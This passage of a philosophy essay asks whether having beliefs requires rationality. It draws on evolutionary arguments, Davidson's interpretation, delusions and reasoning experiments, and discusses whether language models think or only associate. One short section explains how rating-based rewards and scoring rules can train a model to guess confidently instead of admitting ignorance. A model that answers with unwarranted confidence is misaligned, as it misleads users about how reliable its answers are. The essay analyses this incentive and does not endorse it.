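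They accept only positive illusions, which are unrealistically favourable beliefs about oneself, one's prospects or the people one loves. In one study they cite, 95% of people rated their partners above the average partner for intelligence, attractiveness, warmth and sense of humour. Such beliefs might help keep couples together while their children are young. Another study followed men who had been diagnosed with AIDS about a year earlier, in the late 1980s, when few people survived the disease for long. Men who scored high on realistic acceptance of death typically died nine months earlier than those who scored low. The association remained after the researchers controlled for age, time since diagnosis, self-reported health and number of symptoms.

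This is suggestive, but the men who accepted that they were dying may have noticed a decline the researchers' measures missed. Surviving longer with an illness is also different from leaving more descendants, which is what natural selection favors. Millikan (2010), a philosopher whose account of biological function McKay and Dennett had used, questioned whether even positive illusions met McKay and Dennett's conditions. Wilson and Lynn (2010) also thought the case for positive illusions was weak, but believed that adaptive belief systems rely heavily on other kinds of false belief.

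McKay and Dennett count Dennett's own earlier work among the sources of the assumption that the beliefs most useful for survival are the most accurate. They still think the assumption is right in most circumstances. If so, Dennett's rule that a system's beliefs will generally be true still works as a rule of thumb. It is least reliable for subjects like illness and love. An observer who uses a dying man's medical results to work out what he ought to believe may be wrong about what he does believe, even if nothing in the man's mind has malfunctioned.

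### Reliable habits in unfamiliar places

Stich objects to the second premise because a way of forming beliefs can be generally reliable without being rational everywhere. He describes a species of toad that learns not to eat a noxious kind of millipede after just one bad experience. The same toad will eat BBs (small metal pellets for an air gun) rolled past it until it is stuffed with them. Its way of identifying food generally works, since toads seldom meet BBs in the wild, but Stich is inclined to say that it is the wrong one to use on BBs. He sympathises with anyone who replies that they have no idea what counts as rational for a toad.

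Stich thinks people overextend their habits of reasoning in much the same way. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross described a tendency to expect causes to resemble their effects, so that people assume great events have great causes and complex events have complex ones. They used it to explain some traditional remedies, such as treating ringworm with chicken droppings, which look like the infection. Stich allows that this habit may have served hunter-gatherers well, but says it is plainly out of place in investigating the causes of cancer or a reactor failure.

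A defender of the premise could say that each habit is rational in the conditions in which it evolved and irrational elsewhere. Stich isn't sure that a habit counts as rational even in those conditions. If it does, the argument still shows only that people are nearly rational about the problems their distant ancestors faced. It gives little reason to expect them to be rational when they choose a mortgage or read a medical test result.

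Dennett sometimes seemed to suggest a more drastic defence, in which "rational" means "favoured by natural selection". Evolved creatures would then be rational by definition, except when they malfunctioned. Stich points out that this would make logic and decision theory useless for working out what a creature ought to believe, because selection sometimes favours processes that depart from both. We would have to study the creature's body, surroundings and history instead, but the intentional stance was supposed to help when that kind of study is impractical. The new definition also wouldn't refute the psychologists' claim that people break the rules of logic and probability, which could be true even if every one of those errors had evolved.

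### Whether selection finds the best design

Selection may also fail to produce a design that it would favour. In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, Dennett (1993) agreed with the geneticist Richard Lewontin that no theoretical principle guarantees that selection will optimise anything. Selection can preserve a useful variation only if the variation occurs, and variations don't occur because they would be useful. Dennett discusses snails whose parasites castrate them. He says the snails may or may not evolve the best available response, even though a biologist might predict that they will. If they don't, the parasites may drive the snails to extinction and die out with them, or the two species may continue in a fairly stable cycle.

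Evolution may also fail to reach a better design because every small step towards it would make the animal worse off. McKay and Dennett mention the human retina, which is poorly arranged, with its light-sensitive cells behind the nerve fibres that carry their signals.

Lewontin had gone further in a famous paper with the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, *The Spandrels of San Marco and the Panglossian Paradigm* (Gould and Lewontin, 1979). They criticised what they called the adaptationist programme, in which biologists divide an organism into traits and explain each trait as the best design for some function. If a trait is clearly not the best, the biologists explain the shortfall as a compromise that benefits the whole organism. Gould and Lewontin called this Panglossian after Dr Pangloss in Voltaire's *Candide*, who thinks that noses were made to carry spectacles.

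Their title refers to St Mark's in Venice, where the dome rests on rounded arches. Any such dome leaves tapering triangular spaces, called spandrels, between the arches. Artists decorated these spaces with mosaics that fit so well that a visitor might think the architect had made the spaces for them. Gould and Lewontin suggest that some biological traits have a similar origin. *Tyrannosaurus* probably used its tiny front legs for something, but they may have shrunk only as a side effect of its head and hind legs growing larger.

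Gould and Lewontin's more serious complaint was that adaptive explanations often could not fail. David Barash had placed a stuffed male bluebird near the nests of two pairs while the resident male was away, once before the female laid her eggs and twice afterwards. The returning males were aggressive towards the dummy and their mates the first time, and much less so later. Barash explained that a male has most to fear from a rival before the eggs are laid. But the males might have learned that the dummy was harmless. Barash could have tested this by showing some males the dummy for the first time after the eggs were laid, but he didn't. When other researchers repeated the experiment with a related species, the males never attacked their mates. The researchers kept Barash's explanation and suggested that mates might be harder to replace in the species they studied, so a male had to be more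 careful. They concluded that both results were consistent with evolutionary theory.

A biologist who can always invent a new function for a trait is like an observer who can always ascribe a new belief to someone to make their behavior seem rational. Dennett (1983), in *Intentional systems in cognitive ethology*, accepted this comparison and defended both looking for adaptations and assuming rationality. He wrote that Gould and Lewontin had identified pitfalls for careless researchers but had no fundamental objection to either practice.

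His main example was apparent communication among vervet monkeys, which have an alarm call for leopards. A monkey that gives this call may want the others to climb the trees, or it may want them to believe that a leopard is nearby. Researchers can look for cases where these two desires would lead to different behaviour. For example, a monkey that only wants the others in the trees has no reason to call if they are already there. Used this way, the assumption of rationality suggests experiments whose results can count against any particular interpretation.

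That is a good defence as long as researchers do the experiments and accept the results, but it doesn't show that the assumption is true. Gould was less opposed to adaptive explanation than the paper's tone might suggest. In *The Pattern of Life's History*, he says that he and Lewontin never meant to deny natural selection, only the claim that it is responsible for everything in the form of organisms.

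### Testing an optimality model

John Maynard Smith defended mathematical models of optimal behaviour in *Optimization Theory in Evolution* (1978). He argued that biologists who build these models assume that nature optimises, rather than testing whether it does. They test more specific hypotheses, such as what the animal is able to do and which quantity its behaviour maximises.

Geoffrey Parker's work on dung flies in the 1970s is a standard example. The longer a male mates with a female, the more of her eggs he fertilises, but each extra minute adds less than the one before. Staying longer also delays his next mating. Let G(t) be the proportion of eggs that he fertilises in t minutes, and let S be the time he spends on each mating cycle finding a female and guarding her while she lays. He fertilises eggs at the highest rate if he chooses the t that maximises

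G(t) / (S + t)

Parker estimated S at a little over 150 minutes, and the model predicted that a mating would last about 41 minutes. The observed average was about 36. If lost time had not mattered to the male, he should have stayed for about 100 minutes, long enough to fertilise nearly all the eggs. The result therefore supports the hypothesis that lost time is the main disadvantage of a long mating. The five-minute difference between prediction and observation may be due to some other disadvantage that the model leaves out.

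A modeller could always close such a gap by inventing another cost, which would repeat the mistake in the bluebird studies. To avoid this, the modeller would have to measure the proposed cost separately before using it to explain the flies' behaviour.

Maynard Smith's reply answers much of Gould and Lewontin's criticism of optimality models, but it also limits what the models can show about rationality. If biologists assume optimality to test something else, a successful model can't by itself show that evolved creatures are generally optimal.

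In *Optimality Models and the Test of Adaptationism* (1994), the biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober proposed a way to test that general claim. They distinguished the claim that selection has influenced a trait, which few biologists would deny, from the much stronger claim that selection alone is enough to explain the trait and has made it optimal. To test the stronger claim, a researcher builds a model that includes selection but leaves out other influences, such as chance changes in gene frequencies, and checks whether its numerical predictions fit the data. The predictions have to fit individuals as well as the average. If half the dung flies mated for 20 minutes and half for 52, the average would still be 36, but hardly any fly would mate for the time the model predicts.

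One success would show little, so Orzack and Sober want biologists to repeat the test for many traits and see how often the simple model is good enough. Ways of forming beliefs would be hard to test. Researchers can time a mating fly, but here they would have to measure an animal's beliefs and calculate the best ones for it to have. Stich's questions about the frog suggest that they would struggle with both.

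### What training selects for

People might make a similar argument about an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers train the network by repeatedly changing the weights to improve its score. As with natural selection, whether we should expect a well-designed result depends on what the process rewards.

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a huge collection of text. They measure its errors with a quantity called the loss:

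loss = −(1/N) Σ log P(actual next word | preceding words)

Here N is the number of words predicted, and P is the probability the model gave to the word that came next. With natural logarithms, a word given a probability of 0.5 adds about 0.7 to the sum, and a word given 0.01 adds about 4.6. The formula doesn't measure whether the text is true, so if most writers make the same mistake about a subject, predicting that mistake lowers the model's loss.

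In 2023 Thomas McCoy, Shunyu Yao and colleagues used this fact to predict where language models would fail. They reasoned in *Embers of Autoregression* that a system trained to predict internet text should do better when the task, the input and the correct answer are all common in such text, even on tasks where frequency ought to make no difference. They tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks. One was to decode a cipher that replaces each letter with the letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The same procedure decodes any message, but GPT-4 was right 51% of the time when the decoded message was a probable sequence of words and only 13% of the time when it was improbable.

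Training could have this effect. Suppose a model's imperfect decoding favours a rare word over a common one by 4 to 1, but the common word appears 100 times as often in ordinary text. Together, these figures favour the common word by 25 to 1. Choosing it is sensible for a system that has to predict ordinary text, but if the message actually contains the rare word, a user trying to read it will get the wrong one.

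McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted GPT-4's behavior well by asking what a system well suited to its training task would do. Someone who assumed that GPT-4 was well designed for decoding ciphers would have expected it to decode probable and improbable messages equally well. The experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 was optimal even for predicting text, since a crude bias towards common words would produce the same pattern.

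In 2024 the same researchers tested o1, an early "reasoning model" that OpenAI had trained to work through a problem in writing before answering. It did much better than earlier models, especially on unusual versions of familiar tasks, such as making an acronym from the second letter of each word. But it was still sensitive to probability. Its accuracy on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable, and it tended to write more intermediate text in the improbable cases. Both studies tested models that are now old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. But they show that further training for a different purpose can weaken the effects of the original training without removing them.

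### How far training resembles natural selection

Stich's objections to the evolutionary argument apply to training with little change. A process that rewards results will favour true answers only where true answers score best. Good results on the training data also don't guarantee good results on unfamiliar problems, just as a toad that is good at catching flies will also snap at BBs. And a trained network may have features that, like spandrels, are side effects of something else that lowered the loss.

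Mutations occur whether or not they would help, while the usual training methods calculate which small changes to the weights would reduce the loss and then make them. Training is therefore a far more efficient search, although it can still settle on a design that is worse than some very different alternative. Developers also know exactly what they are rewarding, because they wrote the formula, whereas biologists have to infer what selection favoured from incomplete evidence about the past. Knowing the formula rules out some convenient accounts of what the training was for, but it doesn't explain every behaviour that a network acquires.

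Developers can also reward truth directly, which natural selection cannot do. For example, they can give a model credit only for correct answers to mathematical problems. The claim that the process favours true answers is much more plausible there than it is for rats and berries. There is less reason to accept it for subjects where nobody can check the answers, and a model may reach a correct answer by bad reasoning. Developers often combine several kinds of training, including rewards based on human ratings. If the raters prefer confident answers, training will favour confidence whether or not the answers are right. A model trained this way has no single purpose for which an observer could assume its design is optimal, and whether it has coherent preferences of its own is a further question.

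The penalties for different mistakes also depend on the developers' choices. Suppose they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right then earns 0.05 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. Training on this rule favours guessing, although the same odds favoured caution with the berry. If the developers instead deducted a tenth of a point for a wrong answer, the guess would lose 0.045 points on average and the model would do better to admit ignorance. As with the berry, the behaviour alone doesn't reveal a false belief, because a model that correctly gave its answer a 5% chance of being right would still score best under the first rule by guessing.

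## Whether a system must be rational to have beliefs at all

The arguments from evolution and training treat rationality as something a believer may have or lack. Some philosophers instead hold that a creature that wasn't largely rational would have no beliefs at all, which makes a thoroughly irrational believer a contradiction in terms. If they are right, assuming that believers are largely rational isn't an idealisation, because idealisations are false and this assumption would have to be true.

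The American philosopher Donald Davidson made the best-known argument for this view. In essays from the 1970s, he asked how anyone could come to understand a speaker of a completely unknown language.

### Davidson's argument from interpretation

Imagine a linguist with no dictionary or translator who can tell when a speaker sincerely accepts a sentence, even before she knows what it means. If he accepts a sentence whenever it is raining and rejects it when it is dry, she will guess that the sentence means "it is raining". This guess assumes that he usually knows whether it is raining. If he always got the weather wrong, the same pattern would suggest that the sentence means "it is dry".

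Which sentences he accepts depends both on what they mean and on what he believes, and she can't observe either directly. She is like someone trying to solve one equation with two unknowns. Davidson's solution was to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right, as far as the interpreter can judge, and then to work out the meanings. Philosophers call this the principle of charity. The argument from there to a claim about all believers runs roughly as follows:

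1. An interpreter's basic evidence is which sentences a speaker accepts, and in what circumstances.
2. This evidence can't settle what he means without an assumption about what he believes, or the reverse.
3. The only assumption that allows interpretation to begin is that he is largely consistent and right.
4. There is nothing more to what he means and believes than a fully informed interpreter could work out.
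5. Anyone who means and believes things is therefore largely consistent and right.

Davidson accepted that people are sometimes wrong. In one of his examples, a friend sees a passing ketch and calls it a yawl, a similar sailing boat with its smaller mast in a different position. The friend may have misjudged the boat, or he may use the word "yawl" differently. An interpreter should consider his circumstances. Grüne-Yanoff (2008), in *Action Explanations Are Not Inherently Normative*, lists circumstances that would make the mistake reasonable: somebody has disguised the boat, the friend's eyesight is failing, or a normally reliable person once taught him the wrong way to tell the two apart.

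But each of these mistakes depends on many true beliefs. To mistake a ketch for a yawl, the friend must know that there is a boat in front of him and that it has masts. If he were wrong about all this too, we would have no reason to say that his belief was about a boat.

Davidson also compared ascribing beliefs and desires to measuring length. We can give planks lengths in metres only because "longer than" is orderly: if plank A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. He thought preferences must be similarly orderly before we can say what someone prefers. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea. She has no favourite among the three, so we can't predict her choice by assuming she will pick her favourite.

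Grüne-Yanoff answers with Thomas Schwartz's 1972 theory of choice, which allows circular preferences. Roughly, people choose from the smallest group of options for which they prefer nothing outside the group to anything in it. If the woman likes water less than the other three drinks, the theory predicts that she will take tea, coffee or juice but never water. Her preferences can therefore explain some of her behaviour even though they break a basic rule of rational choice. This shows that no single rule is indispensable, but it is weaker evidence against Davidson's general claim, because her preferences must still be orderly enough to rule out water.

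The third and fourth steps of his argument are the most open to doubt. An interpreter might begin by assuming that the speaker makes much the same mistakes as she does, not that he is largely right. And even if interpreters have to assume rationality, there might be irrational believers whom nobody could interpret. Smithies and colleagues point out that we understand rival hypotheses about the origin of the universe even when we lack the evidence to choose between them, and they see no reason to treat hypotheses about minds differently.

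### How much rationality, and by whose standard

Few philosophers think that belief requires full rationality. In *Minimal Rationality* (1986), Christopher Cherniak argued that no physical system could achieve it. A set of beliefs can be tested for consistency by going through every combination of truth and falsehood for the simple statements they contain, but 138 such statements have 2^138 combinations. Cherniak calculated that a computer checking each one in the time light takes to cross a proton would need longer than the age of the universe.

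His alternative was that a believer must draw some, but not necessarily all, of the sound inferences that would help it get what it wants, and must sometimes notice and remove inconsistencies among its beliefs. This condition is much weaker, but a system that never drew a useful conclusion would still fail it.

Richard Grandy proposed a different standard in 1973, the principle of humanity. An interpreter should choose the interpretation that makes the speaker's beliefs and desires relate to one another and to the world as much like the interpreter's own as possible. Suppose Paul arrives at a party, sees a man drinking from a martini glass, and says that the man with the martini is a philosopher. The glass actually contains water, and the man isn't a philosopher. The only man at the party who is drinking a martini is a philosopher, but he is in the garden, where Paul can't see him. An interpreter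 who only wanted to make Paul right would say that he was talking about the man in the garden. Grandy's principle gives the sensible answer that Paul is mistaken about the man he can see, because we would have made the same mistake.

On Stich's account, to say that someone believes it will rain is to say that she is in a state similar to the one that would lead *us* to say sincerely "it will rain". Among other things, the two states must lead to similar inferences. In a 1983 book, he described Mrs T, an elderly woman with severe memory loss, who would say that President McKinley had been assassinated but couldn't say whether he was dead. It is hard to say that she believes McKinley was assassinated, because she infers so little from it. Stich explains this by saying that her state is too different from ours, so he doesn't need to compare her with a perfect reasoner.

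These standards give different results in important cases. If belief required full rationality, the astronaut who forgot about the asteroid would have no beliefs, and neither would anyone else. He easily meets Cherniak's condition, since he draws useful conclusions all day. He also resembles us, because we forget things too.

Delusions are a harder case for the view that belief requires rationality. People with Capgras delusion say that an impostor has replaced someone close to them, often their spouse. People with Cotard delusion say that they are dead. Smithies and colleagues mention a Cotard patient who visited South Africa, noticed that it was hot, and concluded that he must be in hell. He was still drawing conclusions from his bizarre starting point, which is enough to meet a condition like Cherniak's. Some Capgras patients are upset or aggressive towards the supposed impostor, but others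 live with the supposed impostor quite contentedly and show no concern about what has happened to the person they say is missing.

Cherniak's condition applies to a person's beliefs as a whole, and the contented patient may reason well about everything except the impostor, so the condition doesn't settle whether he really believes in the impostor. For Stich, the answer may depend on why we are asking. The patient's state is similar enough to our own belief for us to predict what he will say to a doctor, but not whether he will call the police.

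Imagine an alien that instantly sees every logical consequence of whatever it learns. It meets even the demand for full rationality, but its states lead to so many more inferences than ours do that, on Stich's account, we would struggle to say what it believes. Our difficulty is better understood as a limit on which beliefs our sentences can describe than as a reason to deny that the alien has any. Stich offered his account as a description of how people ascribe beliefs. As a test of whether a creature has beliefs at all, similarity to the interpreter is too parochial, since the alien could use the same test to conclude that we have none.

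### Belief without any rationality

Smithies and colleagues argue that an alien could have beliefs even if it reasoned badly about everything and so failed all these standards. They accept that ordinary mistakes and known delusions don't refute a modest rationality constraint, so they rely on imaginary cases, which they construct by making small changes to real ones.

They begin with Capgras patients who keep insisting that there is an impostor but do little about it. They think these patients believe what they say, because sincere assertion expresses a feeling of conviction, and being disposed to feel convinced of something is enough for believing it. Next, they imagine a patient who feels just as convinced whenever he considers the matter, but whose conviction isn't sensibly based on evidence and has no sensible effect on what he infers, does or says. If being disposed to feel convinced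 is enough, he has the belief too. They then suppose that all his beliefs are like this, and that the same is true of everyone of his kind. Finally, they imagine a solitary Martian whose convictions feel just like ours but play no rational part in his life.

Smithies and colleagues argue mainly against the philosopher David Lewis, who held that the meaning of "belief" comes from its role in folk psychology, our everyday theory of why people do things. Folk psychology treats people as at least roughly rational, so on his view the meaning of "belief" implies that believers are roughly rational too. He allowed for a madman whose beliefs don't work in the usual way, as long as states of the same physical type do so in most members of his kind. But the solitary Martian has no others of his kind whose states work in the usual way, so Lewis had to deny that he has beliefs. Smithies and colleagues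 find it odd that whether someone believes something should depend on what happens in other members of his species.

Eric Schwitzgebel has offered defenders of the constraint a better reply. He thinks that believing something means having a whole set of dispositions, including to feel convinced, to draw conclusions and to act. Someone with only some of them may be in between believing and not believing. His example is Juliet, a philosophy professor who sincerely says that all races are equally intelligent but whose spontaneous reactions and judgements about individuals are systematically racist. He thinks there is no definite answer to whether she believes what she says. On this view, the contented Capgras patient may also be an in-between case, and the Martian, who has only the feeling of conviction, doesn't clearly believe anything.

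Smithies and colleagues answer that only a belief that the races are equal explains why Juliet keeps saying so, and that she also has other beliefs that conflict with it. That is plausible for Juliet, but it doesn't work for the Martian, because his convictions don't explain what he says. The Capgras patients were credited with belief because they sincerely assert things, and the imaginary cases lack sincere assertion. The small difference between each case and the one before also doesn't show that the last is still a case of belief. A single grain isn't a heap, even though there is no exact number of grains at which a heap stops being one.

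Defenders of a rationality requirement can also ask what the Martian's convictions are about. Suppose he is convinced that his wife is an impostor. If nothing he perceives, infers, says or does connects this conviction sensibly with his wife, what makes it about her rather than something else? Smithies and colleagues suggest that the way a conviction feels may help to determine its content, perhaps together with its causal links to the outside world, but they leave the full theory for later work. Without that theory, they haven't shown that the Martian has beliefs, though defenders haven't shown that he lacks them either, unless they can show that only rational connections could give his convictions content.

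### Explaining action without assuming rationality

Whether belief requires rationality is a separate question from whether we must assume rationality to explain what someone does by citing her beliefs and desires. Grüne-Yanoff thinks such explanations don't need that assumption. In his view, an explanation only has to show how she got from her beliefs and desires to her action by some general rule, even a bad one, and doesn't have to present her as being as rational as possible.

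One of his examples is a wishful thinker. A man believes that if a lump has grown, he is ill. He desperately wants not to be ill, so he concludes that the lump hasn't grown, although it visibly has. His rule is to deny whatever he thinks would lead to something he doesn't want. This rule isn't part of any theory of good reasoning, but we can use it to explain his denial and to predict that he will dismiss other alarming symptoms too.

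Another example is infant deaths in southern Germany in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Breastfeeding habits were similar within a village, but the proportion of mothers who never breastfed varied by up to 30 per cent between neighbouring regions, and infant deaths varied with it. Grüne-Yanoff says the best explanation is that mothers copied their neighbours, even though they could have seen that more babies survived elsewhere. This example is less convincing, because copying one's neighbours is often a sensible way to look after a baby, and few mothers can have had reliable figures on infant deaths in the next region. At least one woman who moved to Bavaria from the north also faced threats for breastfeeding, though Grüne-Yanoff doubts such pressure was common enough to explain the pattern.

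Grüne-Yanoff limits which rules of reasoning an explanation can ascribe. He rules out reasoning with "tonk", a connective that the logician Arthur Prior invented as a joke in 1960. From any statement p, a tonk reasoner can infer "p tonk q", and from "p tonk q" it can infer q. It can therefore infer any statement from any other, such as "the moon is made of cheese" from "the dock is in the kitchen". An explanation that ascribed this rule would fit every possible action equally well and so explain none of them. Grüne-Yanoff says that the ban on tonk comes from what makes a theory useful, not from norms about how people ought to think. Physicists also have to avoid theories that fit every possible observation, and doing so doesn't require them to assume that planets are rational.

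He makes a good case that we can explain particular actions without presenting them as rational. But his account keeps some of Davidson's requirements. He says it is meaningless to ascribe to someone the belief that A and the belief that not A at the same time. And his wishful thinker is a competent speaker of English whose other beliefs we can work out in the usual way. We need to know that the man fears illness and understands what a growing lump would mean before we can see his denial as wishful thinking. Davidson could accept this explanation, because he required people to be only largely rational.

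### Datteri's fallacious robot

Datteri goes further in separating beliefs from rationality. An observer can use a fixed rule to predict what a robot vacuum cleaner will do from its beliefs and desires, without considering whether the rule is rational. He argues that the reverse is also possible. For example, an observer might judge that a thermostat does the best it can to keep a room at a steady temperature, without thinking that it wants anything.

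Someone who takes the intentional stance toward a robot relies on a single rule, that the robot does the most rational thing given its beliefs and desires. Datteri contrasts this with more specific rules, one of which is a well-known fallacy: if the robot believes b, and believes that if a then b, it comes to believe a. Suppose a household robot believes that if it is Friday, it is laundry day. If the family does an extra wash one Tuesday and tells the robot that it is laundry day, the robot will follow the fallacious rule and conclude that it is Friday. If it puts the bins out on Fridays, an observer who knows the rule can predict that it will put them out three days early, but an observer who expects the most rational action will not predict this.

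This is a clear example of how beliefs can help predict behaviour without any assumption of rationality. It doesn't quite show that the robot could have those beliefs while reasoning so badly, and Davidson's argument suggests why. Suppose the robot always infers "it is Friday" from "it is laundry day" and never the reverse. We could then say we had misread its stored rule, which really means "if it is laundry day, it is Friday". On this reading, its logic is perfect and it has one false belief about the family's habits. To insist that the robot is committing a fallacy, we need other evidence of what the rule means. For example, the robot might also start the laundry every Friday without being told, as a correct use of the original rule would lead us to expect, but then it is reasoning well at least some of the time.

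Datteri's distinction matters for research on how people see robots. Marchesi and colleagues developed the InStance, a questionnaire that shows people 34 scenes with a humanoid robot called iCub. In one, the robot leans towards a distracted opponent's playing cards. People move a slider to show whether they prefer the description that it was trying to cheat or that it briefly lost its balance. Researchers have used the answers to measure whether people take the intentional stance. Datteri objects that the answers show at most whether people ascribe mental states to the robot, not whether they expect it to act rationally. Someone who thinks the robot wanted to cheat may expect it to cheat cleverly, stupidly or by a fixed routine, which matters if she has to decide what to do near it.

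He contrasts the questionnaire with an experiment on one-year-olds by Gergely and colleagues (1995). The infants repeatedly watched a ball go round an obstacle to reach a point on the other side. After the researchers removed the obstacle, the infants were more surprised when the ball took the same curved path than when it went straight, although the straight path was new to them. They seem to have expected the ball to take the most direct route available, which is a simple expectation of rationality.

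### Do language models think?

If thinkers have to be rational, we might be able to show that a language model doesn't think by showing that it isn't rational. Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, argue in this way:

1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. ChatGPT therefore does not think.

The argument is valid because its two premises together contradict the supposition that ChatGPT thinks. According to *How LLMs Might Think* (Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager, 2026), Stoljar and Zhang call a thinker rational if most of its inferences are correct, and an inference correct if the beliefs it starts from entail or support the conclusion.

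To support the first premise, Stoljar and Zhang imagine something that never responds correctly to its evidence. They say it would be better to conclude that it isn't a thinker than that it is a spectacularly irrational one. This resembles Davidson's view, but it supports only a weaker claim than the premise, something like Cherniak's condition that a thinker must get some inferences right. A system that got 30% of its inferences right would not be rational by Stoljar and Zhang's definition, but the imaginary case gives no reason to deny that it thinks. With the weaker premise, the argument would need a stronger second premise, that ChatGPT would get no inferences right.

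Stoljar and Zhang defend the second premise by arguing that any beliefs ChatGPT started from would be about patterns of words. A statistical fact about which words tend to follow "Paris" is no evidence about the city, so if ChatGPT went on to form beliefs about Paris, it would be confusing words with things. This confusion would affect all its inferences about the world, so the argument might support the stronger premise too. A chatbot's good test results don't refute the argument by themselves, because the dispute is over what the chatbot's states are about.

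But the beliefs probably wouldn't have to be about words. Training rewards a model for predicting text, but the states a process produces needn't be about what it rewards. Natural selection rewards reproduction, yet animals have states about berries and predators. People also learn a great deal about cities they have never visited by reading about them. Saying that ChatGPT's conclusions are about words as well wouldn't help much either, because its inferences might then be correct. In that case it would be rational about words, and the second premise would be false. Stoljar and Zhang acknowledge this possibility but think it offers little comfort to anyone who hoped that ChatGPT thinks about the world.

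Gottlieb and colleagues attack the first premise instead. They say that a system is irrational, in the relevant sense, only if it makes incorrect inferences. An incorrect inference is still an inference, and making inferences is a kind of thinking, so an irrational system thinks. A maths teacher who finds a bad step in a pupil's proof doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. Similarly, if a lioness has learned that giraffes get stuck in sandy riverbeds, and she attacks one where the sand is slightly too shallow and gets kicked in the head, she has still made an inference.

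Gottlieb and colleagues are right about the pupil and the lioness, but each of those two also makes many correct inferences. Stoljar and Zhang can agree that every incorrect inference is an inference and still deny that a system could make only incorrect ones. Similarly, coins could not all be forgeries, even though any one of them might be, because there would be no real money to forge. Gottlieb and colleagues have a better argument, which concerns what an inference is. On one theory they discuss, a system makes an inference when a built-in general rule takes it from one thought to another because of the thoughts' structure. The theory allows this rule to be a fallacy, like the one Datteri's robot follows, so if the theory is correct, a system could reason by bad rules alone. A follower of Davidson would reply that we still have to explain what the system's thoughts mean.

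### Thinking by association

Gottlieb and colleagues don't conclude that language models reason badly. They suggest that if these models think, they probably only associate one thought with another, and so are neither rational nor irrational. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Norwegian fish dish, may feel sick whenever she smells it again. Learning that somebody had poisoned that particular meal won't stop the nausea, because an association doesn't respond to reasons. It weakens through *extinction*, when she smells the dish many times without becoming ill, or through *counterconditioning*, when she comes to connect it with something pleasant. Their argument has two premises:

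1. If we can directly change a step from one thought to another only by extinction or counterconditioning, and not by giving reasons, the step is probably associative.
2. We can directly change a language model's steps only in those ways.

The first premise is reasonable as a test, since it claims only that the step is probably associative. To support the second, they review the ways people change a model's behaviour. Further training on text resembles extinction. A model that has learned to follow "sleep" with "furiously" will lose the habit if it is trained on enough text in which other words follow "sleep". Training on human ratings resembles counterconditioning, because low scores discourage a kind of answer. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of words more random, is in their view more like putting electrodes in someone's brain, because it changes the output without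 acting on any particular step of thought.

A teacher's marks can gradually stop a child from always subtracting the smaller digit from the larger, but that doesn't show that the child was only associating numbers. If training can change both associations and inferences, then the fact that it changes a model's steps isn't evidence that the model has only associations. Whether it does depends on whether we can also change those steps by giving the model reasons.

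The obvious way to do that is to talk to it. If a user shows a model that 1 goes with 3, 2 with 5 and 3 with 7, the model can work out that 4 goes with 9. Gottlieb and colleagues admit that this looks like learning, and not much like association. But they point out that a conversation doesn't alter the model's weights. They think any beliefs a model has are stored in its weights, so it can't acquire a belief from what a user tells it. And if the model doesn't believe what the user said, it can't treat the statement as a reason.

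Requiring beliefs to last seems too strict. Some people with severe amnesia can't form lasting memories, but they can follow an argument and change their minds about something they heard a minute ago. We would normally say they believed it for that minute. A model's weights stay the same during a conversation, but its internal activity changes with each new piece of text and affects what it writes next. If a user says a meeting has moved from Monday to Tuesday, the model can revise a travel plan, and revise it again if the user admits to a mistake. Gottlieb and colleagues would need to explain why a temporary state that guides these revisions isn't a belief, without assuming that beliefs have to be permanent. Even if the state is a belief, a sensible revision doesn't prove the model made an inference, because a sufficiently rich set of associations might produce the same plan.

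## Whether errors show a lack of competence

Even philosophers who think that believers must be rational accept that people make many mistakes. We can attribute bad reasoning either to a defect of competence or to an error of performance, in which something interferes with an ability the person has. Anyone who attributes every mistake to interference can keep assuming that people are rational whatever they do. Philosophers and psychologists began to argue seriously about this after experiments found short, simple problems that most intelligent adults get wrong.

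### The four cards and Linda

The psychologist Peter Wason devised the best known of these problems, the selection task. In a version that Stich describes, Wason and his colleague Philip Johnson-Laird showed people four cards, each with one half masked. Two cards showed only their left half, one with a circle and one without. The other two showed only their right half, again one with a circle and one without. People had to name the cards they needed to unmask to find out whether, among these four, every card with a circle on the left also had one on the right.

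The correct answer is the card showing a circle on the left and the card showing no circle on the right. These are the only cards that could turn out to have a circle on the left and none on the right, the one combination that would break the rule. Only 5 of 128 university students got this right. The most common wrong answers were both cards showing a circle and just the card showing a circle on the left.

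People did much better in one experiment when they had to check envelopes against the postal rule "if it is sealed, then it has a 5d stamp on it" (5d meant five old British pence). Of the 24 people tested, 22 chose correctly. A realistic story isn't always enough, though. Richard Griggs and James Cox found in 1982 that the postal rule didn't help students in Florida, who had no experience of such rules. But nearly three quarters of students solved a problem about under-age drinking that had the same logic.

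The other famous problem is about probability. In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who as a philosophy student had cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. They asked which was more probable, that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85% of the students chose the feminist bank teller. This can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

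P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Stich reports an earlier experiment with the same pattern. When people thought a man was probably a Republican and probably not a lawyer, they rated him more likely to be a Republican lawyer than to be a lawyer. Kahneman and Tversky suggested that people judge how closely the man resembles each stereotype and average the results. Someone who gave him 0.8 for Republican and 0.1 for lawyer would get 0.45 for Republican lawyer, even though the correct answer can't be above 0.1.

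The wording of a question also affects how many people make errors. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to estimate what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, which is part of the first. When asked instead how many of 100 men fell into each group, only about 25% made this mistake.

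*Reason and Rationality* describes a widely discussed view that such experiments have "bleak implications" for ordinary people. On this view, people lack the competence to handle many reasoning problems and rely on simple rules of thumb that cause predictable errors.

### Cohen's argument from intuition

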